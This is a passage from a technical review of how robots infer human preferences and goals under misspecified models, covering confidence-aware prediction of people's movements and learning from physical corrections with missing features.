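The Boltzmann model also correctly identifies the best behaviour for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other. This guarantee doesn't cover the people in Kwon and colleagues' study who mostly chose the worse option at a yellow light.

A wrong discount factor is more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a slightly wrong one can do a lot of damage, although in 2022 they had presumed it would do little. Their argument works roughly as follows. A person can go straight to a destination or stop on the way. Their preferences may also include a bonus of 95 for stopping and a penalty of 100 on the next step. If their discount factor is 0.95, they value the later penalty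 at 95, so the two cancel and the robot can't tell from their behavior whether they have these extra preferences. But if the robot plans with a discount factor of 0.90, the penalty counts for only 90, and stopping gains 5. Larger bonuses and penalties can make this gap arbitrarily large, even when the two discount factors are nearly equal.

A wrong model of how things move causes the same trouble. Suppose that on a slippery floor, a step to the right is equally likely to go straight right or along either diagonal. One person gets 1 point for any rightward movement. Another gets 2 points for moving diagonally and loses 1 for moving straight right. Both average 1 point per step, so they behave identically. On a floor with good grip, the step would go straight right, so the first person would take it and the second would avoid it.

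This result differs from the proportional bounds of Hong and colleagues because the two analyses allow for different preferences. Skalse and Abate consider every possible reward, including ones with bonuses and penalties that cancel out. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single θ, which rules out such ambiguity. A robot with only a few weights, such as those for a mug's height and tilt, may be unable to represent the rewards that cause the problem. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of rewards could remove the problem, provided the set still includes the true one. That is hard to ensure because a robot with fewer features is more likely to lack one that somebody cares about.

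*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives a milder result, under its own assumptions, for a robot that has only an approximate model of how the world changes and must estimate what it can't see. With suitable tuning, the bias in the learned preference shrinks with the square root of the error in those estimates, so halving the bias requires cutting the error to a quarter.

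### Teachers, biases and missing options

People may act differently when they know a robot is learning from them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a "literal" person, who does what they want, with a "pedagogic" one, who tries to show the robot what they want. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal person uses the grass and the pavement equally often, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden then sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it raises that probability to 67%. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it raises it to 100%, which is 33 percentage points too high if the person is actually literal.

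They prove that in any task where the person and robot share the same payoff, a robot that wrongly assumes a literal person does at least as well as one that wrongly assumes a pedagogic person. A robot that assumes a literal person does at least as well with a pedagogic person as with a literal one, because the teaching is meant to help it. With a literal person, that robot does at least as well as one that assumes a pedagogic person, because its model is correct.

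Milli and Dragan tested this on data from 60 people who moved through grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points. The literal robot inferred which colours were safe more accurately, even from people who were trying to teach, though the difference for that group was not statistically significant. Part of the reason may be that only 70% of the people trying to teach fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. Simulating that mixture cut the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90%, which explains only part of the shortfall.

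A model that predicts people better can still make the robot's inferences worse. Milli and Dragan construct a small dataset in which one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as another does. Yet a robot using the better predictor gives the true preferences a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for a robot using the other model. This qualifies the optimism of Hong and colleagues, because reducing the divergence lowers the upper bound on the inference error, but the error itself can still rise within that bound.

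Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. A robot that treated these people as merely noisy could infer their preferences less accurately than one that ignored their behavior and kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to consider a bigger one. The robot concludes that the bigger reward isn't worth much more to them. In many cases, a robot that knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong still did much better than one that assumed noise.

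A human bias can make preferences easier to infer if the robot knows the bias exactly. In a simulated motorway merge with four possible preferences, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever they wanted, and the robot's probability for the true preference stayed at about 25%, the chance level. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead revealed more about their preferences, because those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake. With these drivers, the probability rose to a geometric mean of about 50%.

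A robot also needs to know what else the person could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheap one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging. Similarly, if someone in a wheelchair can push a robot's arm sideways but can't reach high enough to lift it, a robot that overlooks this may infer that they don't want the arm any higher.

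Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes on four grids with lava, measuring regret against a robot that knew the person's real options. Median regret was zero for every type of mistake. In the worst type, the robot considered options the person lacked, including the best one overall, and overlooked options the person had. Mean regret was then 2.06 and the maximum was 24.7, while the maximum for the two most similar types was 1.6 or less. In one case, the person had only two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot thought a shorter route with less lava was available and didn't know about the worse route the person had avoided. It therefore concluded that the person liked long routes and lava, when they actually disliked both.

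Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming that people have many options. A longer list is more likely to include something worse than what the person chose, which makes this reversal less likely. The advice is based on randomly generated sets of options, and the researchers had not yet tested it on the options real people overlook.

### From a wrong preference to a harmful action

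A guaranteed limit on the error in θ doesn't limit the harm a robot can do. Hong and colleagues say they can't bound the robot's performance in a new environment, because some environments amplify small differences between the learned preference and the true one.

The distance between inferred and true weights can be a poor guide to how differently a robot will behave. If a robot's only weight is for how much a person likes it to keep away, values of 0.01 and −0.01 are almost the same but call for opposite behaviour. Values of 1 and 10 are far apart, yet they rank all motions identically. In the merging experiment of Chan and colleagues, one inference method produced weights that pointed about 3 degrees away from the true ones for the most short-sighted drivers, 20 degrees for those who planned five steps ahead, and 70 degrees for those who planned seven. A car that acted on these weights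 earned normalised returns of 0.94, 0.98 and 0.86, respectively. The most accurate weights did not give the best driving, and weights that were almost unrelated to the true ones still did fairly well.

Skalse and Abate use a better measure, which compares how two reward functions rank behaviour. It is 0 when the rankings are the same and 1 when they are opposite, and a small value guarantees low regret. But the guarantee applies only to the dynamics and discount factor used to calculate the measure.

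Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address what happens when the environment changes. To a first approximation, the loss in a new environment is half the squared error in θ multiplied by the sensitivity of the best behaviour there to that error. An error of 0.1 in the weight on a mug's tilt causes a loss of 0.01 where the sensitivity is 2, and 1 where it is 200. Their method selects the available environment where demonstrations would reveal most about the weights that are still uncertain, and it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. For environments outside the available set, some error can remain however much data the robot collects. If people don't act as the human model assumes, this adds a further error proportional to how far their behaviour falls short of optimal.

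These measures all count losses on the scale of the person's preferences, which can make a dangerous mistake look trivial. Suppose a person puts a penalty of 0.50 on each second a robot's arm spends near their head, but the robot has inferred 0.45. A shortcut past the head saves time worth 0.48 for each second the arm is there. The person would refuse the shortcut, but the robot takes it. The loss is only 0.02 per second, yet the arm will hit the person if they stand up as it passes.

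## Can a robot notice that its model does not fit the person?

When the person at the bench reached for object C, the robot's human model gave their movements a probability of only about 1 in 9,000, but the robot ignored this clue. A robot that tracks how improbable people's movements are can notice that its model fits badly, even if it can't tell what is wrong. Fisac and colleagues worked out a way to do this in 2018, and researchers still build on it.

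### Inferring confidence along with the goal

Their robot treats β as something hidden that it has to infer, much like the person's goal. It considers about ten values of β, spaced on a logarithmic scale, and updates its belief in each one after every action it sees:

b′(β) = P(u | x; β, θ) b(β) / Σ_β̃ P(u | x; β̃, θ) b(β̃)

The likelihood comes from the Boltzmann model. With only a few possible goals, the robot can hold a joint belief over β and θ. Otherwise, it estimates θ separately and uses the latest estimate to update β.

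A model that fitted the person a minute ago may not fit them now, perhaps because they have started looking for something they lost. So between updates, the robot moves its belief slightly towards giving every value of β the same probability, which gradually reduces the influence of older observations.

The robot predicts the person's movement one step at a time. At each step, it calculates how likely each action is from each place the person might have reached, and averages the results over its belief about β. The predicted positions form a narrow path towards the goal if β is probably high, but spread out in many directions if it is probably low. The planner then has to find a path through a much wider area that the person might enter.

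Allowing for the possibility that β is 0 would have helped the robot at the bench. Suppose the hand can make five different movements, so each has a probability of 0.2 if β is 0. If the model fits, each movement towards C has a likelihood of 0.06 under A and 0.02 under B, as before. Starting from equal probabilities for the four combinations of goal and confidence, the robot gives β = 0 a probability of 98.6% after three movements towards C. It gives A a probability of 51%, instead of the 96% it reached when it assumed that its model fit.

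### Trust builds slowly and collapses at once

A robot might consider only two values of β, 10 and 0.05, and give each a probability of 50%. The person can take one of three actions, worth 0, −1 and −2.

| Value of the action taken | Its probability if β = 10 | Its probability if β = 0.05 | Belief in β = 10 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.995% | 35.0% | 74% |
| −1 | 0.0045% | 33.3% | 0.014% |
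| −2 | 0.0000002% | 31.7% | 0.0000007% |

The best action raises the robot's belief in β = 10, the high-confidence value, only to 74%, because someone acting almost at random would also take that action about a third of the time. Since no probability can exceed 1, a good action can multiply the odds on β = 10 by at most 2.9, while the worst action can divide them by many millions, which all but eliminates that value. After five best actions in a row, the belief reaches 99.5%, but a single second-best action then cuts it to 2.5%.

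If evidence never fades, a robot that starts from even odds and sees one worst action must see 18 best actions to return to even odds. If it moves its belief 2% of the way towards equal probabilities after each update, it needs only four. Faster fading therefore shortens the time the robot stays cautious after a surprise.

This asymmetry favours safety because a robot that relies on a bad model may move into the space the person is about to enter, while one that doubts a good model usually only wastes some time on a detour. In the example, the robot needs several observations before it risks relying on the model, and only one to stop relying on it.

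### Sixteen walkers and a simulated drone

Fisac and colleagues replayed 48 recorded walking trajectories from three environments to their simulated drone. The people walked at roughly 1 m/s and the drone could fly at no more than 0.25 m/s, so it had to plan ahead to stay out of their way. The researchers defined a collision as the drone entering, at any height, a 0.3 m wide square centred on the person. The planner limited the predicted probability of a collision to 1%.

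When people walked straight to a goal in the drone's model, the drone that inferred β was about as safe and as fast as the two with β fixed at 0.05 and 10, so inferring β had little effect on safety or speed when the model was right.

In the coffee spill scenario, the drone that inferred β stayed further from people than the other two drones and also reached its goal sooner. In the scenario with the unlisted goal, inferring β saved several seconds but did not keep the drone further from people.

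The 1% limit may partly explain why the drone with β fixed at 0.05, which should have been the most cautious, came closer to people at the spill. If a person were equally likely to be anywhere in the 3.66 m square flying area, the probability that they were in any particular 0.3 m square would be only 0.7%. A drone whose prediction was this spread out could treat every point as safe. The planner enlarges the 0.3 m square to allow for the drone's tracking errors, which raises this probability. Spreading out a prediction makes a robot more careful only until the probability at each point falls below the limit.

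### What the estimate leaves out

The drone's estimate of collision risk is also too optimistic. The planner needs the probability of a collision over a whole path, but to save computing time it uses the highest probability at any single moment. A path with ten moments of 0.9% risk would therefore pass the 1% check. If those risks were independent, the probability of a collision somewhere along the path would be 8.6%. The true figure is probably lower, because someone who is out of the way at one moment tends to be out of the way at the next. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the drone to replan as its predictions change. That seems reasonable for a slow drone with room to turn, but less so for a robot already within reach of a person.

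They also assume that people don't react to the robot, and people in a recording can't. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) dropped this assumption for simulated cars. Its robot car jointly infers β and whether the other driver is leading (expecting the robot to make room) or following (making room for the robot). The car uses the result to adjust a safety filter, which takes over when a collision might become unavoidable.

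In a roundabout, a filter that guarded against everything the other driver could physically do had an override rate of 23.3 with drivers who behaved as the model predicted. Inferring both β and the driver's role reduced the rate to 4.7. A version that inferred β but assumed drivers ignored the robot had a rate of 24.7, no better than the worst-case filter. Its model could not account for drivers who slowed down to let the robot in, so confidence in the model stayed low. Leaving out β was more dangerous. A version that inferred the driver's role but always relied on its model collided in 25% of its encounters with a distracted driver who never responded to the robot, whereas the method that inferred both had no collisions.

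These results suggest that a robot that ignores its own effect on people will mistake ordinary politeness for a failure of its model. It will stay safe, but it may be too cautious to be of much use.

The robot can't tell from a low β what is wrong. The person may be avoiding a spill, heading for an unlisted goal, pacing while on the phone, or making way for the robot, and poor tracking could produce the same low β. Fisac and colleagues suggest using low confidence as a cue to re-estimate the model's parameters, but this can't help if the model has no parameter for what is missing. A high β can also be misleading. If object C stands directly behind A, a hand reaching for C looks just like a hand reaching for A, and the robot becomes more confident with every movement until the hand passes A.

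The robot also needs time to learn from what it sees. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) showed how to calculate that time in advance. They treat the robot's belief as the state of a dynamical system and the person's actions as the input that changes it. They search for the actions that keep the robot uncertain for longest but are still plausible for somebody with a given goal.

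They applied this to a simulated car turning left across the path of another car, which might go straight or turn. The robot's planner guards against both possibilities for a set time and then commits to one. With a rule-of-thumb time of 0.33 seconds and even starting odds, the smallest gap between the cars averaged −0.76 m, meaning they overlapped. With the calculated worst-case time, it averaged 0.55 m. A planner that never committed kept a slightly larger gap, 0.73 m, but ended up 6.9 m from its goal on average, compared with 3.4 m. The calculation covers only the goals on the robot's list, so it gives no limit on how long a robot might take to notice a goal that isn't on the list.

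More computing power has removed some of the delay. Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a real wheeled robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 m room with up to five people. With five people, the robot updated its predictions 11 times a second and drove at 0.7 m/s on average. The researchers still saw near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and the people. They also saw people change course because of the robot, which the model doesn't account for.

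Cautious predictions from a low β protect people only as far as the planner acts on them. With several people in the room, the predicted positions filled most of the free floor and the robot became too cautious, so the researchers ruled out fast movement in the predictions for anyone the camera detected as standing still. That frees some floor, but the robot then gives almost no probability to such a person suddenly striding off. The planner also penalises only collision probabilities of 10% or more, ten times the drone's limit. In the trials with five people, the robot kept to its previous path whenever it could not find a clear one.

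### Has the person changed their mind?

When a person switches to another goal on the robot's list, the robot has the right hypothesis but may have almost ruled it out. One remedy is to include a small chance of a switch in every belief update, which Huang and colleagues set at 1%.

Suppose the person at the bench makes 20 movements towards A, each with a likelihood of 0.8 if the goal is A and 0.3 if it is B, and then switches to B. A robot that assumes a fixed goal needs 20 movements towards B before its odds are even again. If the robot instead allows for the 1% chance of a switch, its belief in A never rises above about 99.4%, and four movements towards B are enough to make B the more likely goal.

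The update still treats each movement on its own, which is a weakness in tasks with many shared steps. The method Ghose and colleagues published in November 2025 looks back over the whole task instead. It keeps up to three lists of past actions that might still matter and adds each new action to all of them. It checks every list against a large collection of known ways to reach each goal. If no single goal fits any of the lists, the robot concludes that the person has switched goals.

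The robot then has to work out which earlier actions are still useful. It drops past actions one at a time, starting with those that serve the fewest goals, until the rest are consistent with the latest action. If the person switches from making a smoothie to making a parfait, having fetched yogurt may still be useful, but having turned on the blender would not. The robot also chooses its next actions to make the person's goal clearer, doing the tasks that many recipes share and leaving the person those that distinguish one recipe from another.

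The simulations covered all 870 possible switches from one of 30 recipes to another, and the researchers averaged the results over three trials. The simulated cooks either kept one goal, switched once without making mistakes, or switched once and made a mistake on 10% of their steps. A cook and robot needed 28.7 steps on average if neither did anything wrong. The new method stopped making wrong guesses sooner than the earlier Bayesian filter when cooks switched goals, but both methods made their last wrong guess about halfway through when cooks kept the same goal.

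The cooks prone to mistakes are the most useful test, because a mistake can look like a switch. They took about 14 of the 28.7 steps, so roughly three-quarters of them would have made at least one mistake. The method still did better than the filter, presumably because it can drop a mistaken action from its lists just as it drops an outdated one.

The setting was also simpler than real use in other ways. The person and the robot took turns, neither could repeat an action, and the robot knew every goal the person might have. If a cook made something else, their actions would fit none of the robot's recipes, and it would conclude that they had switched to another recipe it knows. The robot also needed 2 to 5 seconds to choose each action, which is acceptable between steps of a recipe but far too slow when a person's hand is closing on the gripper.

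### Errors that change what the robot does

A robot that reacts to every mismatch between its model and the person will often slow down for mistakes that don't affect its plan. Nakamura and colleagues' regret measure can identify which mistakes affect the plan.

They computed regret for 96 simulated driving scenarios of 20 seconds each and picked out the 20 with the highest values. These overlapped by only 35% with the 20 scenarios that had the largest prediction errors. In one scenario with a large prediction error, the robot kept predicting that a faraway car would change lanes, which had no bearing on its own driving. Another existing detector, which compares the reward a robot receives with the reward it expected, flagged all 96 scenarios, probably because the robot's expectations were poor throughout. On the small wheeled robot, the run that ended in a collision had a regret of 0.307,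 compared with 0.053 for a run with a harmless wrong prediction and 0.078 for one with a correct prediction.

High-regret scenarios are also useful for improving the predictor. The researchers retrained it on the 20 worst of 76 scenarios and tested it on new ones. The total collision penalty in the new high-regret scenarios fell by 65%, from 10.8 to 3.8. Retraining on 20 random scenarios reduced it only to 7.2, while retraining on all 76 reduced it to 1.2. Only three of the new scenarios had high regret, so these results could easily change with more data.

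A robot can calculate regret only after it knows what the person did, which is too late to prevent the collision that the measure detects. Nakamura and colleagues leave two things to future work: warnings during an interaction, and robots that handle objects together with people. The measure also relies on the robot's own planner to decide which action was best. If a robot has wrongly inferred that someone doesn't mind an arm passing close to their head, it will calculate little or no regret for a close pass.

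*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, September 2026) supports the basic idea in a much simpler setting, a small grid world where an agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. The study tested 55 predictive models. Each predicted 12 quantities, half of which had no effect on the task. Total prediction error had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with the agent's success, where −1 would mean that more error always goes with less success. The correlation was −0.84 for error in the quantities that did affect the task. Two models whose total errors differed by 1% had success rates of 97% and 37%.

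This experiment involved no people, and the researchers knew in advance which quantities mattered. When they tried to estimate which ones mattered from a learned model, they did not succeed. Which quantities matter also depends on the task, since a colour that is irrelevant in one task can show which of two goals is dangerous in another. A robot beside a person would have to work out for itself which of its predictions matter, and this experiment offers no reliable way to do that.

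### From walkers to an arm

The method for inferring β should carry over fairly well to an arm that shares a workspace with someone without touching them. Fisac and colleagues wrote their equations to cover this case, with a reaching hand in place of a walker. Their walking experiment is weaker support, because a hand moves in three dimensions and often faster than a person walks, which leaves the robot less time to collect evidence. The person also watches the arm and adjusts to it, and Tian's version without reactions lost its advantage in that situation.

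Much less of the drone's method applies once the arm is in contact with the person. The drone responds to low confidence by keeping its distance, and its test measured success by that distance. An arm that is supporting somebody's weight or holding the other end of a table can't back away like that, and letting go may be the most dangerous option. It needs another response to low confidence, such as yielding more easily or learning less from a push its model can't explain.

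An arm in contact with a person also has trouble detecting what the person did. The drone could observe where people walked, but the force an arm measures may come from a hand or from the weight of whatever it is carrying. Jaszczuk, Perdikaris and Figueroa (2026), in *Multimodal Interaction Estimation for Contact-Aware Adaptive Impedance Control*, trained a classifier to distinguish the two from a quarter of a second of force readings and a 3D image of the scene. In about an hour of tests with three people and a real arm, the classifier was right 91.9% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a method that applied thresholds to the force alone. The difference was largest for vertical pushes, which closely resemble a load, where the classifier was right 91% of the time and the force-only method 40%.

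The classifier made a decision every 80 milliseconds, so an error rate of 8% means about one wrong decision a second. If the arm mistakes a push for a load, it may hold its course against the person instead of yielding. If it mistakes a load for a push and uses it to update β, it will lower its confidence in a model of the person that may be accurate.

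## How should a robot learn from a push it may not understand?

Once an arm has recognised that a person is pushing it, it has to determine what to learn. Under impedance control, it gives way and then returns to its planned path without learning anything. Much of the research on physical corrections starts instead from a rule that Losey and colleagues developed between 2017 and 2021, which updates the arm's estimate of the person's preferences after every push. This works well if the robot has a feature for whatever the person is trying to correct, but otherwise the robot learns something false.

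### The standard rule

The robot first works out which path the person seems to want. A push lasts only a moment, so the robot extends it into a smooth bend in the path it had planned:

x_deformed = x_planned + μ A⁻¹ u

Here u is the push, measured as a torque at each joint, μ sets the size of the bend, and A determines how the bend spreads to the points before and after the contact. The robot then adds up each feature along both paths, which gives the totals Φ_planned and Φ_deformed, and updates its weights:

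θ′ = θ − α(Φ_deformed − Φ_planned)

Bobu and colleagues use this form, in which the weights are penalties. If a push reduces a feature, the penalty on that feature goes up. The learning rate α sets how much the weights change.

Suppose an arm is carrying a cup too high. Its only feature is height above the table, summed over all the points on its path, and a downward push reduces the total from 5.0 to 4.2. If α is 0.5, the penalty on height rises by 0.4, and the arm plans a lower path for the rest of the task. It will also stay low over a second table, because it has learned a preference and not just a new path. In the first of two user studies by Losey and colleagues, people managed to teach an arm through pushes, and they preferred arms that learned from them.

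The rule follows from Bayes' rule under two assumptions. The robot's prior is a bell curve with variance α, centred on its current weights θ. The likelihood of the deformed path is proportional to exp(−θ′·(Φ_deformed − Φ_planned)), so the robot expects people to bend its path in ways that reduce the total penalty. The most probable θ′ is then the one that maximises

−θ′·(Φ_deformed − Φ_planned) − ‖θ′ − θ‖² / 2α

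and setting the derivative to zero gives the update above. Nothing in this expression allows for the possibility that the person was correcting something the robot has no feature for.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a woman who pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, and her push also lowers the arm slightly towards the table. If the total height falls by 0.2, the robot raises its penalty on height by 0.1 and moves the arm down, although she only wanted it further away. She will probably push again, and the arm may then move even lower.

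### Comparing the push with an easier one

Bobu and colleagues propose a remedy that relies on people not wasting effort. If the woman had wanted the arm lower, she would have pushed it straight down, which takes less force than a sideways push that happens to lower it. So the robot looks for the smallest push, u*, that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If u* is much smaller than the push it measured, the person was probably trying to do something else.

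Ideally, the robot would infer β and θ together, as the drone of Fisac and colleagues can do with a few goals. That is too slow for an arm with continuous weights that has to respond while somebody is pushing it. Bobu and colleagues therefore assume that the person first chooses which features the new path should have, and then chooses a push that produces them. In their Boltzmann model, a push is less likely the higher the penalty on the resulting path and the greater the effort, λ‖u‖². All pushes that produce the same features have the same path penalty, so it cancels out:

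P(u | Φ_deformed, β) ∝ exp(−βλ‖u‖²)

The weights θ no longer appear, which means the robot can estimate β without knowing what the person wants. To turn this into a probability, it has to integrate over every push that would have produced the same features. It approximates that integral with a bell curve around u*, and the log-probability becomes

−βλ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) log β + constant

where k is the number of dimensions in a push, or 7 for an arm with seven joints. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the estimate:

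β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

In an example with k = 7 and λ = 1, a person gives a push with ‖u‖² = 4. If the smallest push with the same effect has ‖u*‖² = 3.5, the person wasted little effort and β̂ is 7. If ‖u*‖² is 0.5, most of the push did nothing to the known features and β̂ is 1. If, for simplicity, height is the only feature and only the downward part of a push changes it, the first push points about 21 degrees away from straight down and the second about 69 degrees.

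Under this formula, pushing twice as hard in the same direction cuts β̂ to a quarter, because effort grows with the square of the force. Bobu and colleagues do not discuss this side effect.

| Push | ‖u‖² | ‖u*‖² | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, 21 degrees off | 4 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Moderate, 69 degrees off | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Hard, 21 degrees off | 16 | 14 | 1.75 |
| Light, 69 degrees off | 1 | 0.125 | 4 |

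A light, badly aimed touch gets a higher β̂ than a hard, well-aimed shove. The light touch does little damage because it barely changes the robot's path. The shove's lower β̂ is more worrying, because someone who pushes the arm away in alarm may be the person the robot most needs to learn from.

### From β̂ to a smaller lesson

A value of β̂ means little by itself, so the robot has to learn which values are typical of pushes it can explain. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a robot arm as it carried a cup, correcting one thing each time: its distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup. The arm did not learn during these trials. Afterwards, the researchers calculated β̂ several times for each push, using different sets of features, so that the same push could count as explained or unexplained.

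β̂ was significantly higher for explained pushes (p = 0.0017). The unexplained ones had values close to 0, while the explained ones varied widely, because some people aimed their pushes better than others. This presumably means that the robot will also discount some clumsy pushes that it does have a feature for. People often changed several features by accident, so the researchers calculated a separate β̂ for each feature.

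They fitted one curve to the β̂ values for explained pushes (E = 1) and another to those for unexplained pushes (E = 0). Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule then gives P(E = 1 | β̂), the probability that a push with a given β̂ is explained. For example, if a β̂ of 7 were nine times as common among explained pushes as among unexplained ones, that probability would be 90%. It would be 20% for a β̂ of 1 if that value were four times as common among unexplained pushes.

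The new update multiplies the standard one by a fraction w:

θ′ = θ − α w (Φ_deformed − Φ_planned)

w = P(E = 1 | β̂) L₁ / (P(E = 1 | β̂) L₁ + P(E = 0 | β̂) L₀)

L₁ is the likelihood of the change in features if the person intended it, and L₀ is the likelihood if it was an accident. If the two are equal, w is P(E = 1 | β̂). The downward push on the cup would then raise the penalty on height by 0.36 instead of 0.4, and the woman's sideways push would raise it by 0.02 instead of 0.1. The robot follows the standard rule when it is certain that it can explain a push (w = 1) and leaves the weights unchanged when it is certain that it can't (w = 0).

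L₀ is a bell curve around the features of the planned path, and designers have to choose its width. If the curve is far too wide or far too narrow, L₀ shrinks towards zero, w approaches 1, and the robot learns from every push again. Bobu and colleagues set the width using their recorded pushes and had no automatic method.

Discounting makes the robot learn a false lesson more slowly but does not always prevent it. If w is 0.2, five similar pushes change the weights as much as one push under the standard rule, and people tend to push again when the first push hasn't worked. The update also treats every push as a separate event. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) describes a method that uses the connections between successive pushes, which might show that several have the same purpose.

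### What people noticed

Bobu and colleagues then tested the full method on an arm with 12 people, in a two-by-two design. The arm used either the standard rule or the scaled update, and it either had or lacked a feature for what people were correcting. In two of the four tasks the arm carried a cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. Participants first watched the path they were supposed to teach, so everyone had the same preference. When the feature was missing, the researchers also told them to correct any unwanted changes the arm made in response to their pushes.

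When the feature was missing, regret was significantly lower with the scaled update (p = 0.001). The weights also moved around less (p = 0.0025), which fits with the arm no longer swinging back and forth. When the robot had the feature, regret did not differ significantly between the two methods (p = 0.9991). There was no sign that the scaled update stopped the robot from learning about features it had, but a study of 12 people could easily miss a small loss.

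Participants noticed less unintended learning with the scaled update (p = 0.0046). Their ratings of whether the robot completed the task and whether it understood them did not differ significantly (p = 0.348 and 0.46). That makes sense, because neither robot could learn to hold the cup upright without a feature for its angle, and the scaled update only kept the arm from also changing its height.

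When the robot ignores a push, the person doesn't get what they asked for. After the woman pushed the arm away from her body, it would no longer drop towards the table, but it would return to a path too close to her. She would have to push it again, hold it off, or move. For her, this robot behaves much like one under plain impedance control, which is safer than learning the wrong thing but leaves the original problem in place. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022) lists two other responses to a push the robot can't explain. The robot can learn from the push in proportion to its confidence, as here, or stop and ask the person to teach it what it is missing.

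### When the wrong feature explains the push

The method's main weakness is that a missing feature can change together with a known one. Suppose the woman's laptop is on the table in front of her, and the robot has a feature for distance from the laptop but none for distance from her body. Pushing the arm away from her body now also pushes it away from the laptop. If her push is the easiest way to move the arm away from the laptop, ‖u‖² equals ‖u*‖², the denominator of β̂ is zero, and the robot's confidence is unlimited. The robot then learns to avoid the laptop and cannot detect the mistake.

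Bobu and colleagues observed this problem in the study where people guided an arm through whole demonstrations. Some of the paths that kept a cup away from people's bodies also kept it away from a laptop. When the same test was run with the person in a different position, the robot correctly had low confidence in all its hypotheses. The people wanted the same thing and the robot had the same features in both tests, so whether it noticed the gap in its features depended on where the person was. When the researchers combined all 12 demonstrations from the ambiguous arrangement, confidence was low again, though avoiding the laptop was still the leading explanation. Varied evidence therefore helps, but a robot may get only one push during a task.

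The method also makes the opposite error, treating people's natural movements as noise even when the robot has the right feature. The robot's height feature summed the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the mathematically best path lowered the cup at once and then moved it along just above the table. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so the robot needed several demonstrations to work out what they wanted. As with the drone, the robot can't tell from a low β̂ what is wrong.

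*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, October 2026) proposes a way to separate features that change together. When a person drags a robot's arm away from a laptop, the drag also moves the arm away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these could be the reason for the correction. The proposed system keeps the arm's motion fixed and lets the person change the scene instead. If the person moves the laptop until the motion becomes acceptable, only the laptop's position can explain why it is now acceptable.

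The researchers tested this with a cup standing next to a laptop, where the robot had to avoid only the laptop. All their models failed to learn this from corrections to the arm and instead avoided the area where both objects had stood. A model that scored each object by its type and its position relative to the gripper came close to the true preference when it learned from edits to the scene. Two other models, which had to learn the relations between objects, also learned from these edits but avoided too wide an area. The researchers made all the corrections and edits themselves, so we don't yet know how well ordinary users would do. Editing the scene also suits a teaching session better than a live task, since a person can't rearrange the table while an arm is moving towards them.

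### Teaching the robot what it is missing

A robot could respond to an unexplained push by learning a new feature. Bobu and Peng recommend teaching the feature with traces, because people are bad at rating a feature with numbers and a network would need a great many ratings. In a feature trace, the person guides the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from directly above a laptop to well off to one side. A neural network then learns a function whose value falls along each trace, with similar values at the start of every trace and similar values at the end. Bobu and Peng report that traces give more reliable results than ratings and take people far less effort.

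In Ngui and colleagues' simpler test, with no cup beside the laptop, every model learned to avoid the laptop from traces of the arm's motion. This way of teaching poses a safety problem because each trace begins in the place the robot should avoid. A person teaching an arm to stay away from their head would have to start by holding it next to their head. Ngui and colleagues use a virtual arm in extended reality, which removes that danger.

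A new feature can also be wrong. If the person gives too few traces, the robot may learn a function that works only near the laptop's usual position. The robot could then fail to explain a later push despite already having a feature for it. Bobu and Peng point out that it would need to determine whether to improve the old feature or add another.

### Other ways to limit a false lesson

Several other methods keep the robot's features as they are and change how it learns from pushes. In *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, Losey and O'Malley (2018) have the robot track how uncertain it is about each weight. They replace the learning rate α with a Kalman gain, which changes a weight more when the robot is unsure of it and less when corrections are noisy. In their example, a person pushes a coffee cup away from a laptop and, because the table is nearby, away from the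 table too. A robot using the standard rule learns to avoid both. With this method, the robot is confident about the laptop but knows it is unsure about the table. It can then avoid the table to be safe, or set up a situation where the next correction will reveal more about it. Simulated robots that used their uncertainty learned faster.

This does not help with a missing feature, because the robot's uncertainty falls by the same amount whatever the person does. For example, if a single weight has a variance of 1, corrections have a noise variance of 1, and the path's feature changes one-for-one with the weight, the weight's variance falls to 0.5 after one correction, 0.33 after two and 0.25 after three. These figures would be the same if none of the corrections had anything to do with the feature, so a robot can become steadily more certain while learning from pushes it has misunderstood.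 Losey and O'Malley treat the predictability of this fall in uncertainty as an advantage, since the robot can calculate in advance which situation would teach it most.

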